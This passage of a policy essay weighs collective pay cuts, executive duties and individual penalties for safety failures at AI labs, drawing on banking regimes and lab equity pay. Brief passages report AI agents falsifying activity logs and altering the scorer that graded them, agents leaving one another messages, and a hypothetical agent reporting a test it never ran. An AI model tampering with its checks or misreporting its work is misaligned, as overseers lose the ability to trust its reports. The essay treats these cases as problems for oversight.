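The two experiments suggest different remedies for different kinds of safety work. Suppose eight engineers each look after one part of a filter that works only if all eight parts do. If each of the other seven parts has a 90% chance of working, one engineer's care can affect whether the filter works only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If that chance rises to 99%, her care matters 93% of the time, so she has more reason to be careful when her colleagues are. Suppose instead that eight reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching the same fault. One reviewer's work matters only if the other seven miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time. More careful colleagues would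 make this even rarer, so the lab might do better to give the job to one or two named people with enough time to do it.

### Answering for the process or the result

A lab that names someone responsible must also decide what that person answers for. Under process accountability, people must explain how they reached a decision, whatever the result, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews an extensive literature on how accountability affects judgement. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites that review for the general finding that experiments tended to favour process accountability. People who had to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better, and were less inclined to stick with a failing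 plan just because they had already invested in it.

Psychologists have proposed several reasons for the difference. Being held responsible for a result can make people so anxious that they think less flexibly, and it doesn't show them how to do better. A researcher who knows he won't be penalized for bad luck if his methods were sound can safely mention a test that went badly. If he will lose money after any failure, he has more reason to look for a colleague who might share the blame, or to avoid the difficult work.

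But having to explain a decision helps only under certain conditions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People think more critically when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, respect the audience but don't know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can say that. According to an experimental article from Tetlock's research programme, people who don't know often look for the weaknesses in their own arguments first.

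At the invented lab, the head of engineering might have to explain the filter to a chief executive who obviously wants to launch on Friday. She would be tempted to build a good case for launching then. She might give a more honest assessment to an outside reviewer whose preference she didn't know, particularly if he asked before she had told anyone that the filter was ready.

*Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff, suggests that professionals do respond to what their audience wants. In a simulated meeting, researchers, account managers and creative staff from several agencies considered evidence about an advertisement. Being accountable sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information.

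Patil and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that the laboratory results apply to companies. First, in most of the experiments, participants held accountable for their process didn't know what the assessors considered good reasoning, so they had to think of an approach that would satisfy almost anyone. Employees usually know what their company expects, and may follow its procedure even when it is poor. Second, the experimenters often invited these participants to explain themselves in an interview, while those held accountable for results sometimes got only a bonus for being right, so some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may have come from treating people with respect.

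It also seems to help less with complicated judgements. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found in three studies that it consistently improved judgement on relatively simple tasks, but not on tasks where people had to consider the clues together. Checking that staff have run all 12 safety tests is more like the simple tasks, while working out why AI agents are leaving one another messages is more like the complicated ones.

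### A ten-month test

The largest and longest test in this debate favoured holding people accountable for outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to be accountable for how they made their forecasts, how accurate the forecasts were, or both. Participants had up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update their forecasts at any time. All had the same training.

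The people accountable for outcomes were scored only on accuracy. For those accountable for process, half the score depended on signs of diligence, such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many sources they linked to, and half on how useful trained forecasters rated their explanations. The third group received both kinds of score.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by squaring the gap between each forecast and what happened, so scores ranged from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. They averaged the forecasts within each group before scoring them. The group accountable for outcomes scored 0.28, the group accountable for process scored 0.33, and the group accountable for both scored 0.30. However, people accountable for process shared their knowledge more effectively and helped others improve their forecasts.

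Forecasters who were not held accountable for anything did much worse, scoring 0.41, but that comparison is less reliable. They received no training or feedback, and Chang and colleagues warn that they were not well matched with the forecasters who were held accountable for outcomes.

A lab would find it harder to learn from outcomes than these forecasters did, because they learned the results of their forecasts about three times a month, whereas a lab might go years without a serious failure. Suppose one team has a 2% chance of causing a failure at each launch and a less careful team has a 4% chance. After ten launches, the careful team has an 82% chance of having caused no failures, compared with 66% for the other team. A board that looked only at failures would usually treat them alike. The board could still judge staff on frequent results, such as how many simulated attacks a filter blocks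 each week, and judge launches mainly on how people reached the decision.

The forecasting study also shows why explanations can be worth having even when they don't improve the explainer's own judgement. For example, an explanation written before the attack on Hugging Face could have been useful if it had helped another team at OpenAI see the danger.

### What UK firms told their regulator

The UK's Senior Managers Regime combines the two kinds of accountability. A regulator usually looks at a manager's conduct because something has gone wrong, but then judges her on whether she took reasonable steps. No randomised study has tested the regime. The main evidence on its effects comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), in which about 95% of the 120 firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual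 behaviour.

In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid questions whether the PRA was too optimistic, and points out that the survey covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 regulated firms. A sample of 120 could be large enough if the firms were typical. A more serious problem is that firms were describing their own behaviour to their regulator, and few would want to admit that their senior managers had ignored its rules. The survey also could not show how these firms would have behaved without the regime, because the regime had applied to banks since 2016, alongside other reforms that followed the financial crisis.

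The PRA's evaluation drew on its own information and outside sources, and was not entirely favourable. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* mentions unintended consequences, including a lack of diversity in recruitment. The PRA also considered whether naming individuals weakens a board's collective responsibility. According to Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability*, the PRA called individual and collective accountability complementary if firms approach them correctly, but planned to seek further views on whether they reinforce each other.

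A survey by the banking trade body UK Finance and the law firm Ashurst found that senior managers clearly understood their role and how others could hold them accountable. According to UK Finance's *SMCR*, some respondents also thought that the regime had become too complex and made firms focus on recording decisions and actions instead of looking more broadly at their culture. The focus on records could be the kind of defensive behaviour the experiments found. But a manager who has to write down why she approved a launch may also notice that she has no good reason. We can't tell from the survey how often each of these happens.

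### Interviews at Australian banks

Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, studied the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, the predecessor of Australia's current rules. They used a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations. The interviewees included executives registered under the regime and people who reported to them. They found that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable and encouraged them to think more slowly and carefully about risks.

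Elizabeth Sheedy, a specialist in risk governance, argues in *Before the horse has bolted* that this carefulness spreads because staff copy executives who manage risks more diligently, and the habit eventually becomes part of the culture. She recommends that companies outside banking also give each executive clear responsibilities and make more use of deferred pay and malus. Early results she described before the full study suggested that feeling accountable was not associated with excessive stress at work. Stress was linked instead to a gap between the culture a firm claimed to have and the one executives experienced.

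These findings fit the theory, but they rely largely on what people said about themselves and their colleagues. Slides by Sheedy describe the interviewees as executives in risk, compliance and assurance. They were in a good position to notice changes, but their own work becomes more important when a firm takes accountability seriously. In the early results, registered executives felt the most accountable, perhaps partly because they were the most senior.

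There was no clean control group either. The regime covered the largest Australian banks from July 2018 and all other deposit-taking institutions from July 2019. Comparing the two groups during that year would mix the effect of the regime with differences between large and small banks. The official inquiry into Commonwealth Bank in 2018 and a money-laundering scandal at Westpac may also have made bankers more careful, independently of the regime.

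### Why are there so few cases?

A&O Shearman counted three successful UK actions by mid-2024, or about one every three years. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh noted in *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* that in Australia, APRA had brought no enforcement action under the banking regime by February 2021.

One explanation is that clear roles helped get problems fixed without punishment. The PRA sees its regime mainly as a tool for supervision, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020). A supervisor worried about a bank's payment systems can look up which manager runs them and call. If that manager fixes the problem in a week, nobody needs to impose a fine, and no case appears in the count.

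The threat may also be empty. The PRA acknowledged that cases take a long time, and Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh report concerns that the design of the Australian regime might make it hard to enforce. If one serious lapse in twenty led to a fine the size of Carlos Abarca's £81,620, the expected fine for a lapse would be £4,081, less than he earned in two working days. There was also a public finding against him, which may well worry executives more than the money.

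Executives can face sanctions from their own boards as well as from regulators. Westpac's chief executive and chairman left after the money-laundering scandal, and Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh treat their departures as a sign that boards are willing to hold executives accountable themselves. If such departures are common, counting only regulators' cases underestimates the threat to executives. If firms force executives out mainly when a scandal becomes public, executives have a strong reason to avoid scandals but a weaker one to fix problems that nobody outside the firm knows about.

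The Australian study gives some support to the view that clear roles matter, because executives reported feeling more accountable when APRA had punished no one. But the regime was new, so they may have expected enforcement cases to follow. If so, the effect should fade as executives learn that cases are rare, much as generosity faded among first movers in the charity game. Repeated surveys over ten years could test this. It would also help to know how many serious lapses occurred, because three cases would be a much stronger threat if there had been five lapses than if there had been 500.

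### Strangers and colleagues

There are reasons to expect less diffusion of responsibility in an expert team than among the students on the intercom. The students had never met and could not talk to one another about the seizure, whereas lab staff can message a colleague to ask whether she has seen the fault. Darley and Latané thought that communication might have counteracted the diffusion in real emergencies. Colleagues also care about their reputations with people they will see again.

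Specialization could make people less likely to report a fault, because they may leave it to the person who knows most about it, even when that person hasn't seen it. The intercom experiment doesn't support this, since all five extra participants who thought the other listener was a premedical student with emergency ward experience still reported the seizure. But five people are too few to settle the question, and reporting a seizure takes no expertise, whereas AI researchers who see an odd line in a security log may reasonably doubt that they understand it.

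Lab staff also rarely face a choice as clear as the one in Bonn, where participants knew exactly what would die if they took the money. A researcher who skips a test usually thinks the model is probably safe, and an on-call engineer sees many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Naming someone can make her look at an alert, but it doesn't help her tell which alerts are serious. When an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in May 2026, its members may have assumed somebody else was dealing with it, which would be diffusion of responsibility, or they may not have realised it was dangerous.

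The table applies the evidence to the three answers. The ratings in the last column allow for the differences between experiments and workplaces.

| Answer | Cause of diffusion it may reduce | Cause it may worsen | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective cut | The belief that one's care will not matter, if all parts of a system must work and staff expect the cut to make colleagues more careful | Reduced guilt, because everyone pays and nobody stands out. Where colleagues check the same work, also the belief that one more check will not matter | Weak. Experiments with group penalties had mixed effects on effort and better ones on honesty, mostly among strangers |
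| Executive duty | Both causes, for the executive: she knows that the area is hers and cannot easily share the blame | Both causes, for her staff, if they leave problems to her | Moderate that executives feel more accountable, from surveys and interviews. Weak that failures become rarer |
| Individual penalty | Reduced guilt, among people who expect investigators to identify them. If the penalty is for breaking a rule, it applies even when the person believes that her act will not matter | Reduced guilt, among contributors whom the lab does not name. Penalties for bad results may also encourage defensive behaviour | Moderate that people act better alone than in groups. Weak that a penalty on one member of a team has the same effect |

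Making an executive responsible has the most evidence from real companies, but that evidence is mostly about executives rather than their staff. If the invented lab made its head of engineering responsible for the filter, she might start asking about it every week, but her engineers might stop mentioning faults because they assumed she already knew. She could reduce this risk by making one engineer responsible for each part of the filter and asking that person what might be wrong with it.

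## How would each approach work in a frontier AI lab?

A cut to the bonus pool hurts bankers because bonuses make up much of their pay. Frontier labs pay mostly in equity, and some of their leaders may receive no bonus. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its executives' pay when it filed to go public in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 pay at $17.96 million, made up of about $650,000 in salary, $13.3 million in shares and options, and $4 million in other items, including personal security. The breakdown includes no cash bonus, so a 20% cut to every bonus at the company would not have reduced his pay.

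### How labs pay

Anthropic's staff receive two main kinds of award, stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. An RSU turns into a share once its conditions are met. For most of Anthropic's RSUs, the employee has to work there for four years, and the registration of the company's share offering had to take effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026).

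Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) calculates that at that price, the company's outstanding options and RSUs would be worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Many employees probably hold far less than this average. The figure also ignores what option holders must pay for their shares, though at an average of $2.91 each this makes little difference. For someone with $44 million in equity, losing $40,000 of a $200,000 bonus would be trivial.

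Malus could apply to much more pay. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion at the end of June, of which $50.1 billion had vested, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The other $48.1 billion was unvested, as were about a billion RSUs, worth another $85 billion at the offer price. A lab with similar pay could cancel a large sum after a failure if the terms of its awards allowed it. But malus would hit recent hires hardest. An engineer who joined last year may have almost all her equity unvested, while a colleague who joined five years ago, and had more influence on how the lab works, may have very little unvested equity left.

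Fast vesting reduces how much pay malus can cancel. OpenAI used to make new employees wait a year before any of their equity vested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*, it cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and later abolished it, to reassure people who feared losing their jobs before they received any shares. Suppose a researcher gets $4 million of equity that vests monthly over four years, and a failure comes to light after 11 months. With a one-year wait, malus could cancel all $4 million. Without the wait, about $900,000 would already have vested.

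A fast-moving share price also makes the size of a penalty hard to determine. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, had about 8.2 million unvested options at the end of 2025. Financial Express reports that they were worth $134 million at the share price then, but at $83 a share they would have been worth about $667 million. Cancelling a tenth of them would have cost him $13 million or $67 million, depending on the date. The shares then rose from $83 to $111.50 in their first trade, so someone who lost a fifth of their shares that morning would still have ended up richer. A lab could set penalties as a percentage of shares, so that staff could work out in advance how many they would lose, but it could not know what those shares would be worth.

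Equity already works a little like a collective cut. If an engineer holds $6 million in shares and a serious failure would lower the share price by 10%, she would lose $600,000. An extra check that lowers the chance of a failure by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $600 to her, compared with $40 under the bonus cut. But the shares also give her a reason to hurry, because she loses $6,000 if the check delays the launch and the delay lowers the share price by 0.1%. Malus for safety failures would give her more reason to run the check without adding to her reason to rush.

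### What a lab may take back

Anthropic has a policy for recovering executives' pay, but the only trigger Financial Express reports is a financial restatement, which is a correction to accounts a company has already published. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed its shares, requires companies to have such a policy. Its rule covers only pay that depends on financial results, so it does not require companies to recover shares that vest simply because an executive stayed in the job.

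Anthropic's severance terms could work against malus. If the company dismisses Dario Amodei or Daniela Amodei, its president, without cause, it owes that person 24 months' salary, currently $2.76 million, and 12 more months of vesting. An executive dismissed after a safety failure might therefore leave with more shares than one who resigned, unless the failure counted as cause.

Clawing back pay from ordinary staff would be legally risky at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Section 221 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to recover wages they have already paid, and a bonus generally counts as wages once an employee has earned it.

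A lab has more freedom to reduce pay before an employee has earned it. In Prachasaisoradej v. Ralphs Grocery (2007), California's Supreme Court allowed a supermarket chain to base bonuses on each store's profits after costs such as workers' injury claims. Staff had no right to a larger bonus than the formula gave them. By the same reasoning, a lab could announce beforehand that a serious safety failure will shrink the bonus pool.

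In Schachter v. Citigroup (2009), the same court let a bank cancel the unvested shares of a stockbroker who resigned early, because he had not met the condition for earning them. A lab could try to make safety conduct a condition for earning shares too. It would have to do this in new awards, since it generally could not add conditions to existing ones without the holders' consent. Neither case concerned a penalty for a safety failure, so a lab could not be sure that a court would uphold such a condition.

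Vested shares may be easier to recover than cash, because staff may not yet have sold them. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company next reports results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most have to schedule their sales in advance. These limits exist to prevent insider trading, but a lab could also require executives to hold vested shares for several years so that it could still recover them if it discovered a failure late.

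### Who is already named?

An executive duty must be assigned to someone, and labs have already named people for some safety decisions. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may develop or release as a result. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both also agree if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic's models adding little to risks that other AI systems already pose. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

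At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes leadership's final decision under the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind has relied more on committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A pay rule there would have to single out individual council members or treat them as a group.

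The EU's voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies signed, sets out a fuller division of responsibility. A company should specify who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is adequate. It should also give these people enough money, staff and computing power. The closest the code comes to addressing pay is a call for incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.

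None of these documents is itself a pay rule, so Anthropic's chief executive could approve a careless risk report and still see all his shares vest on schedule. But a lab could use the documents to begin a statement of responsibilities. It could list the decisions these people already make, then add responsibilities the documents leave out, such as checking that a filter works in every product.

### Reasonable steps at a lab

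No regulator has said what "reasonable steps" would mean for an executive at an AI lab. The closest debate is about British financial firms that use AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. A week later, the FCA opened the Mills Review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, which was due to report later in 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the committee appears to have heard evidence that fear of personal liability was holding back some uses of AI.

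The FCA and PRA told the committee that they did not need a separate senior management function for AI. Responsibility is therefore likely to fall first on the chief operating officer and the chief risk officer, but Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other senior managers could avoid responsibility by blaming those two. A manager in charge of insurance claims would still be responsible for an AI tool that handles those claims.

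Addleshaw Goddard imagines a senior manager who introduces an AI tool after it has done well in tests. She has taken precautions, but advisers have warned her that it may behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the wait for a decision from a month to two days and gives 95% of customers the same result as before, but it fails badly for the other 5% and does them serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that she isn't personally to blame, but thinks the current rules leave the question open.

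A lab executive would often have a weaker defence than that manager, because the lab that trained a model can run more tests, read its records and delay the release, while a bank that buys the model may be unable to examine it. The harm may also fall on people who never chose to use the tool, like the hospital's patients in the hypothetical case.

The table drafts four reasonable steps for such an executive, drawing on the UK guidance and on recent proposals for labs.

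| Step | What would support her defence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the evaluations | Staff ran every test on a list she had approved in advance, or she recorded a good reason for postponing one | She approved a launch date before seeing any results and never asked which tests were missing |
| Answer warnings in writing | She replied before the launch, with reasons that made sense on the evidence she had | She wrote "noted" and went ahead |
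| Provide resources | She filled vacant testing jobs, or asked for the money and told the board what might happen without it | She left the jobs empty to save money |
| Use the authority to stop | She delayed the launch or limited it to products with a working filter | She had the power to delay but did not use it when results were missing |

The last step depends on whether the lab can afford a delay. Sharma proposes that before a board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should model how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, obligations to customers, cash and pay. If the company would run out of money, the executive's authority to stop is mostly theoretical, and the board is partly responsible for leaving the company unable to afford a delay.

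### Judging the decision

Most of these steps leave written evidence, which makes them easier to judge afterwards. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke et al.) proposes decision records with named owners, which would also provide such evidence. If something went seriously wrong, or there were credible signs that the process had failed, a public review would examine whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and not retaliated against the critic. A reasonable decision would pass the review even if it turned out badly.

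OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how this might work. Suppose the owner had written that expert testers found the model slightly off, that nobody could say why, and that the company would release it to 1% of users for a week while staff read a sample of conversations. She would have had a good defence even if the release had harmed some of those users, but not if she had written only that the test scores were excellent.

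Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the pay and promotion of whoever challenges a decision must not depend on the launch going ahead. This is hard to arrange in a lab that pays in equity. A safety researcher with $3 million in shares gains if a successful launch raises their price, even if her job is formally independent. They propose a supervisory team inside each lab that has the authority to halt certain actions and is paid from a fund shared by all the labs. Its members would have less reason to want the launch, provided they did not own shares in the lab or hope to work there later.

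Little direct evidence supports the proposal. The paper collects 50 older mechanisms, from juries to product recalls, but calls them "principles, not proof". Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which the paper discloses. It also concedes that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper allows for sanctions but does not say how much pay an owner should lose. Its stated purpose is to keep committees from obscuring who is responsible for a decision, not to make one person responsible for an institution's failure.

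### When an AI agent did the work

AI agents now do much of the work that investigators would examine. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and in the third quarter the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who submitted 100 lines a day in 2024 would now submit 4,500, which would take seven and a half hours to read at ten lines a minute. It would be unfair to penalise her for missing one bad line unless the lab had told her which parts a person must check and given her time to check them.

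Suppose one AI agent at the invented lab set up the filter and another ran the safety tests. Either agent might have been pivotal, but neither has any pay to cut. The lab would instead have to consider the engineer who gave the instructions, the colleague who approved the code and the executive who decided how much checking agents' work needed. Addleshaw Goddard sees a similar problem in banks, where one manager may approve a tool but not be responsible for how it performs later.

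Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, who describes its purpose in one line. The agent gets only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and it stops on a set date unless somebody renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though they consider the figure rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey. Under their proposal, a separate system records what each agent does, which matters because an agent's own account may be false. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs and altered the scorer that graded them.

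With a register, the lab would know whom to question first and could see whether the agent had more access than it needed. The lab would still have to assess fault. If the testing agent reported a test it had never run, its owner would be in much the same position as a manager whose deputy had lied to her, and the lab would ask whether the owner had an independent way to check. The owner would look reckless if she had told the agent to produce a pass by Friday whatever it took.

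A register could also make scapegoating easier. A lab could list one junior engineer as the owner of 500 agents and then blame her if one causes harm. The executive who assigned her the agents should have to explain how one person could have supervised them all. For a test that starts hundreds of short-lived agents at once, it would make more sense to name one owner for the whole test.

### The hospital break-in under each approach

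Suppose the invented lab has ten executives with $20 million each in unvested shares, and 390 other staff with $3 million each. The lab's responsibility map puts the chief operating officer in charge of launches. She approved the launch date before any test results came in and never checked whether the tests had finished. The head of research voted for a delay.

The researcher who skipped the ten-day test said so in the launch file. The engineer honestly believed the filter covered both the chat product and the interface that other companies used. The policy reviewer knew the second review was required but skipped it and recorded it as complete.

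Under a collective cut, everyone loses 5% of their unvested shares. Under an executive duty, the chief operating officer loses 30%, and the three department heads lose nothing because they can show they took reasonable steps in their own areas. Under individual penalties with no minimum level of fault, each of the four people whose lapses contributed to the break-in loses 20%.

The combination in the last column is hypothetical, like the lab, although it resembles Westpac's mix of group and individual reductions. Under this combination, every executive loses 10%, and the one responsible for the launch loses a further 30% unless she can show that she took reasonable steps. Other staff lose 30% if they concealed something or were reckless, and otherwise lose nothing.

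| Person | Collective cut | Executive duty | Individual penalties | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief operating officer | $1m | $6m | $4m | $8m |
| Head of research | $1m | $0 | $0 | $2m |
| Policy reviewer | $150,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Engineer | $150,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Researcher | $150,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Recruiter | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total for the whole lab | $68.5m | $6m | $5.8m | $26.9m |

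The collective cut raises the most money, but $58.5 million of it comes from the 390 staff below the executives, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the break-in. The policy reviewer loses nothing for his lie under the executive duty alone. He loses pay under individual penalties, but the engineer who made an honest mistake loses the same amount. The board could vary the percentages, but the formulas for dividing blame would produce several conflicting results.

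Under the combination, most of the chief operating officer's loss depends on her defence. She could argue that the reviewer's false entry would have deceived her even if she had read the launch file. But the researcher had reported the missing test in the same file, so reading it would have given her a reason to stop. If she had read it, asked how dangerous the gap was and limited the launch to the chat product, the attackers could not have used the unfiltered interface. If they had still found another way in, she would probably have kept the $6 million.

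She has to prove that she took reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this reversed burden of proof in 2016, and the same objections apply here. A lab could reply that she controls most of the records and that she faces a loss of pay rather than a regulator's public finding of misconduct. She would still need access to those records after she leaves, and a hearing before someone who had no part in the launch.

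The head of research loses $2 million for a launch she opposed, as she would under any shared cut. A lab that finds this too unfair could halve the group cut for executives who used their own powers to try to prevent the failure.

### Would the combination work?

The penalties may be too small to change the chief operating officer's mind. If a two-week delay lowers the chance of a failure by one percentage point, the combination makes the delay worth $80,000 to her, which is 1% of $8 million. Suppose she also has $20 million in vested shares, and a failure would lower the share price by 10%. Avoiding that loss adds roughly another $40,000. But if the delay itself lowers the share price by 0.5%, it costs her $200,000. The combination would change her decision only if the delay reduced the risk more or lowered the share price less. A lab could raise the penalty or reward executives less for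 anything that raises the share price.

Rival labs could undo the penalties. California makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so an executive can leave for another lab immediately. She normally gives up her unvested shares when she leaves, and the new employer has to compensate her for them. Before the break-in, a rival would have had to offer the chief operating officer $20 million for her unvested shares. The $8 million penalty reduces that to $12 million, which makes her cheaper to hire. If the rival still pays her $20 million, she recovers the whole penalty.

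British regulators introduced a rule for this problem in 2017. When a bank replaces awards that a new hire lost by leaving her former employer, it must let that employer's malus and clawback decisions apply to the replacement awards. AI labs have no such rule. They could agree on one, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors about pay. A lab that feared going first could adopt a rule that takes effect only once a set number of labs have signed up, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for binding commitments to stop training or release.

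Ordinary staff have less reason to leave, since they lose shares only for concealment or recklessness, but a candidate with two similar offers might still prefer the one without a malus clause. According to The Decoder, OpenAI abolished its waiting period when Meta, Google and Anthropic were competing for top researchers. Under that pressure, labs will be reluctant to make their equity less certain.

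The combination would also increase defensive paperwork. A chief operating officer with $6 million at stake might demand signed assurances from everybody and bury the important warning among hundreds of pages. Similarly, TSB's board received a 972-page memorandum but not the letter from its supplier. A lab could limit the launch record to a few pages and require the most serious unanswered objection to come first. Reviewers could also check how often objections changed something, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than the number of launches stopped. If the executive answered 40 warnings in a year and never altered a launch, reviewers should read some of her answers closely.

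The hardest problem may be the lack of a regulator that can fine executives personally. If a British bank lets an executive keep her bonus, the PRA or the FCA may still fine her. The EU can fine companies that break its rules on general-purpose AI, but not their executives. At the invented lab, the board would have to decide whether the failure was serious, whether its own colleague had acted reasonably and whether to take her shares, while still needing her help to repair the damage.

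Anthropic's structure gives its board some independence for a decision of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust will make up a majority of the board. Financial Express reports that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee that oversees executive pay. But Daniela Amodei chairs the board, her brother sits on it, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sharma points out that if the trustees failed to act, outside shareholders could enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year.

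Penalties would also have less effect on founders, who hold large stakes in their companies. Dario Amodei had 1,717,000 unvested RSUs at the end of 2025, and 30% of them would be worth about $43 million at the offer price. Each founder planned to sell shares worth around $250 million in the offering alone, according to Mint. If a founder is the executive responsible for launches, the board may have to rely more on its power to remove him from that job than on cutting his pay.

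A board could make it harder for itself to back down by publishing the scheme before a launch, giving outside investigators access to staff and records, and promising to publish the outcome with reasons. It could still rewrite the policy after a failure, so it might also put the scheme into contracts with large customers or insurers and promise not to weaken it without their consent. A hospital group buying the model could ask for this commitment before signing.
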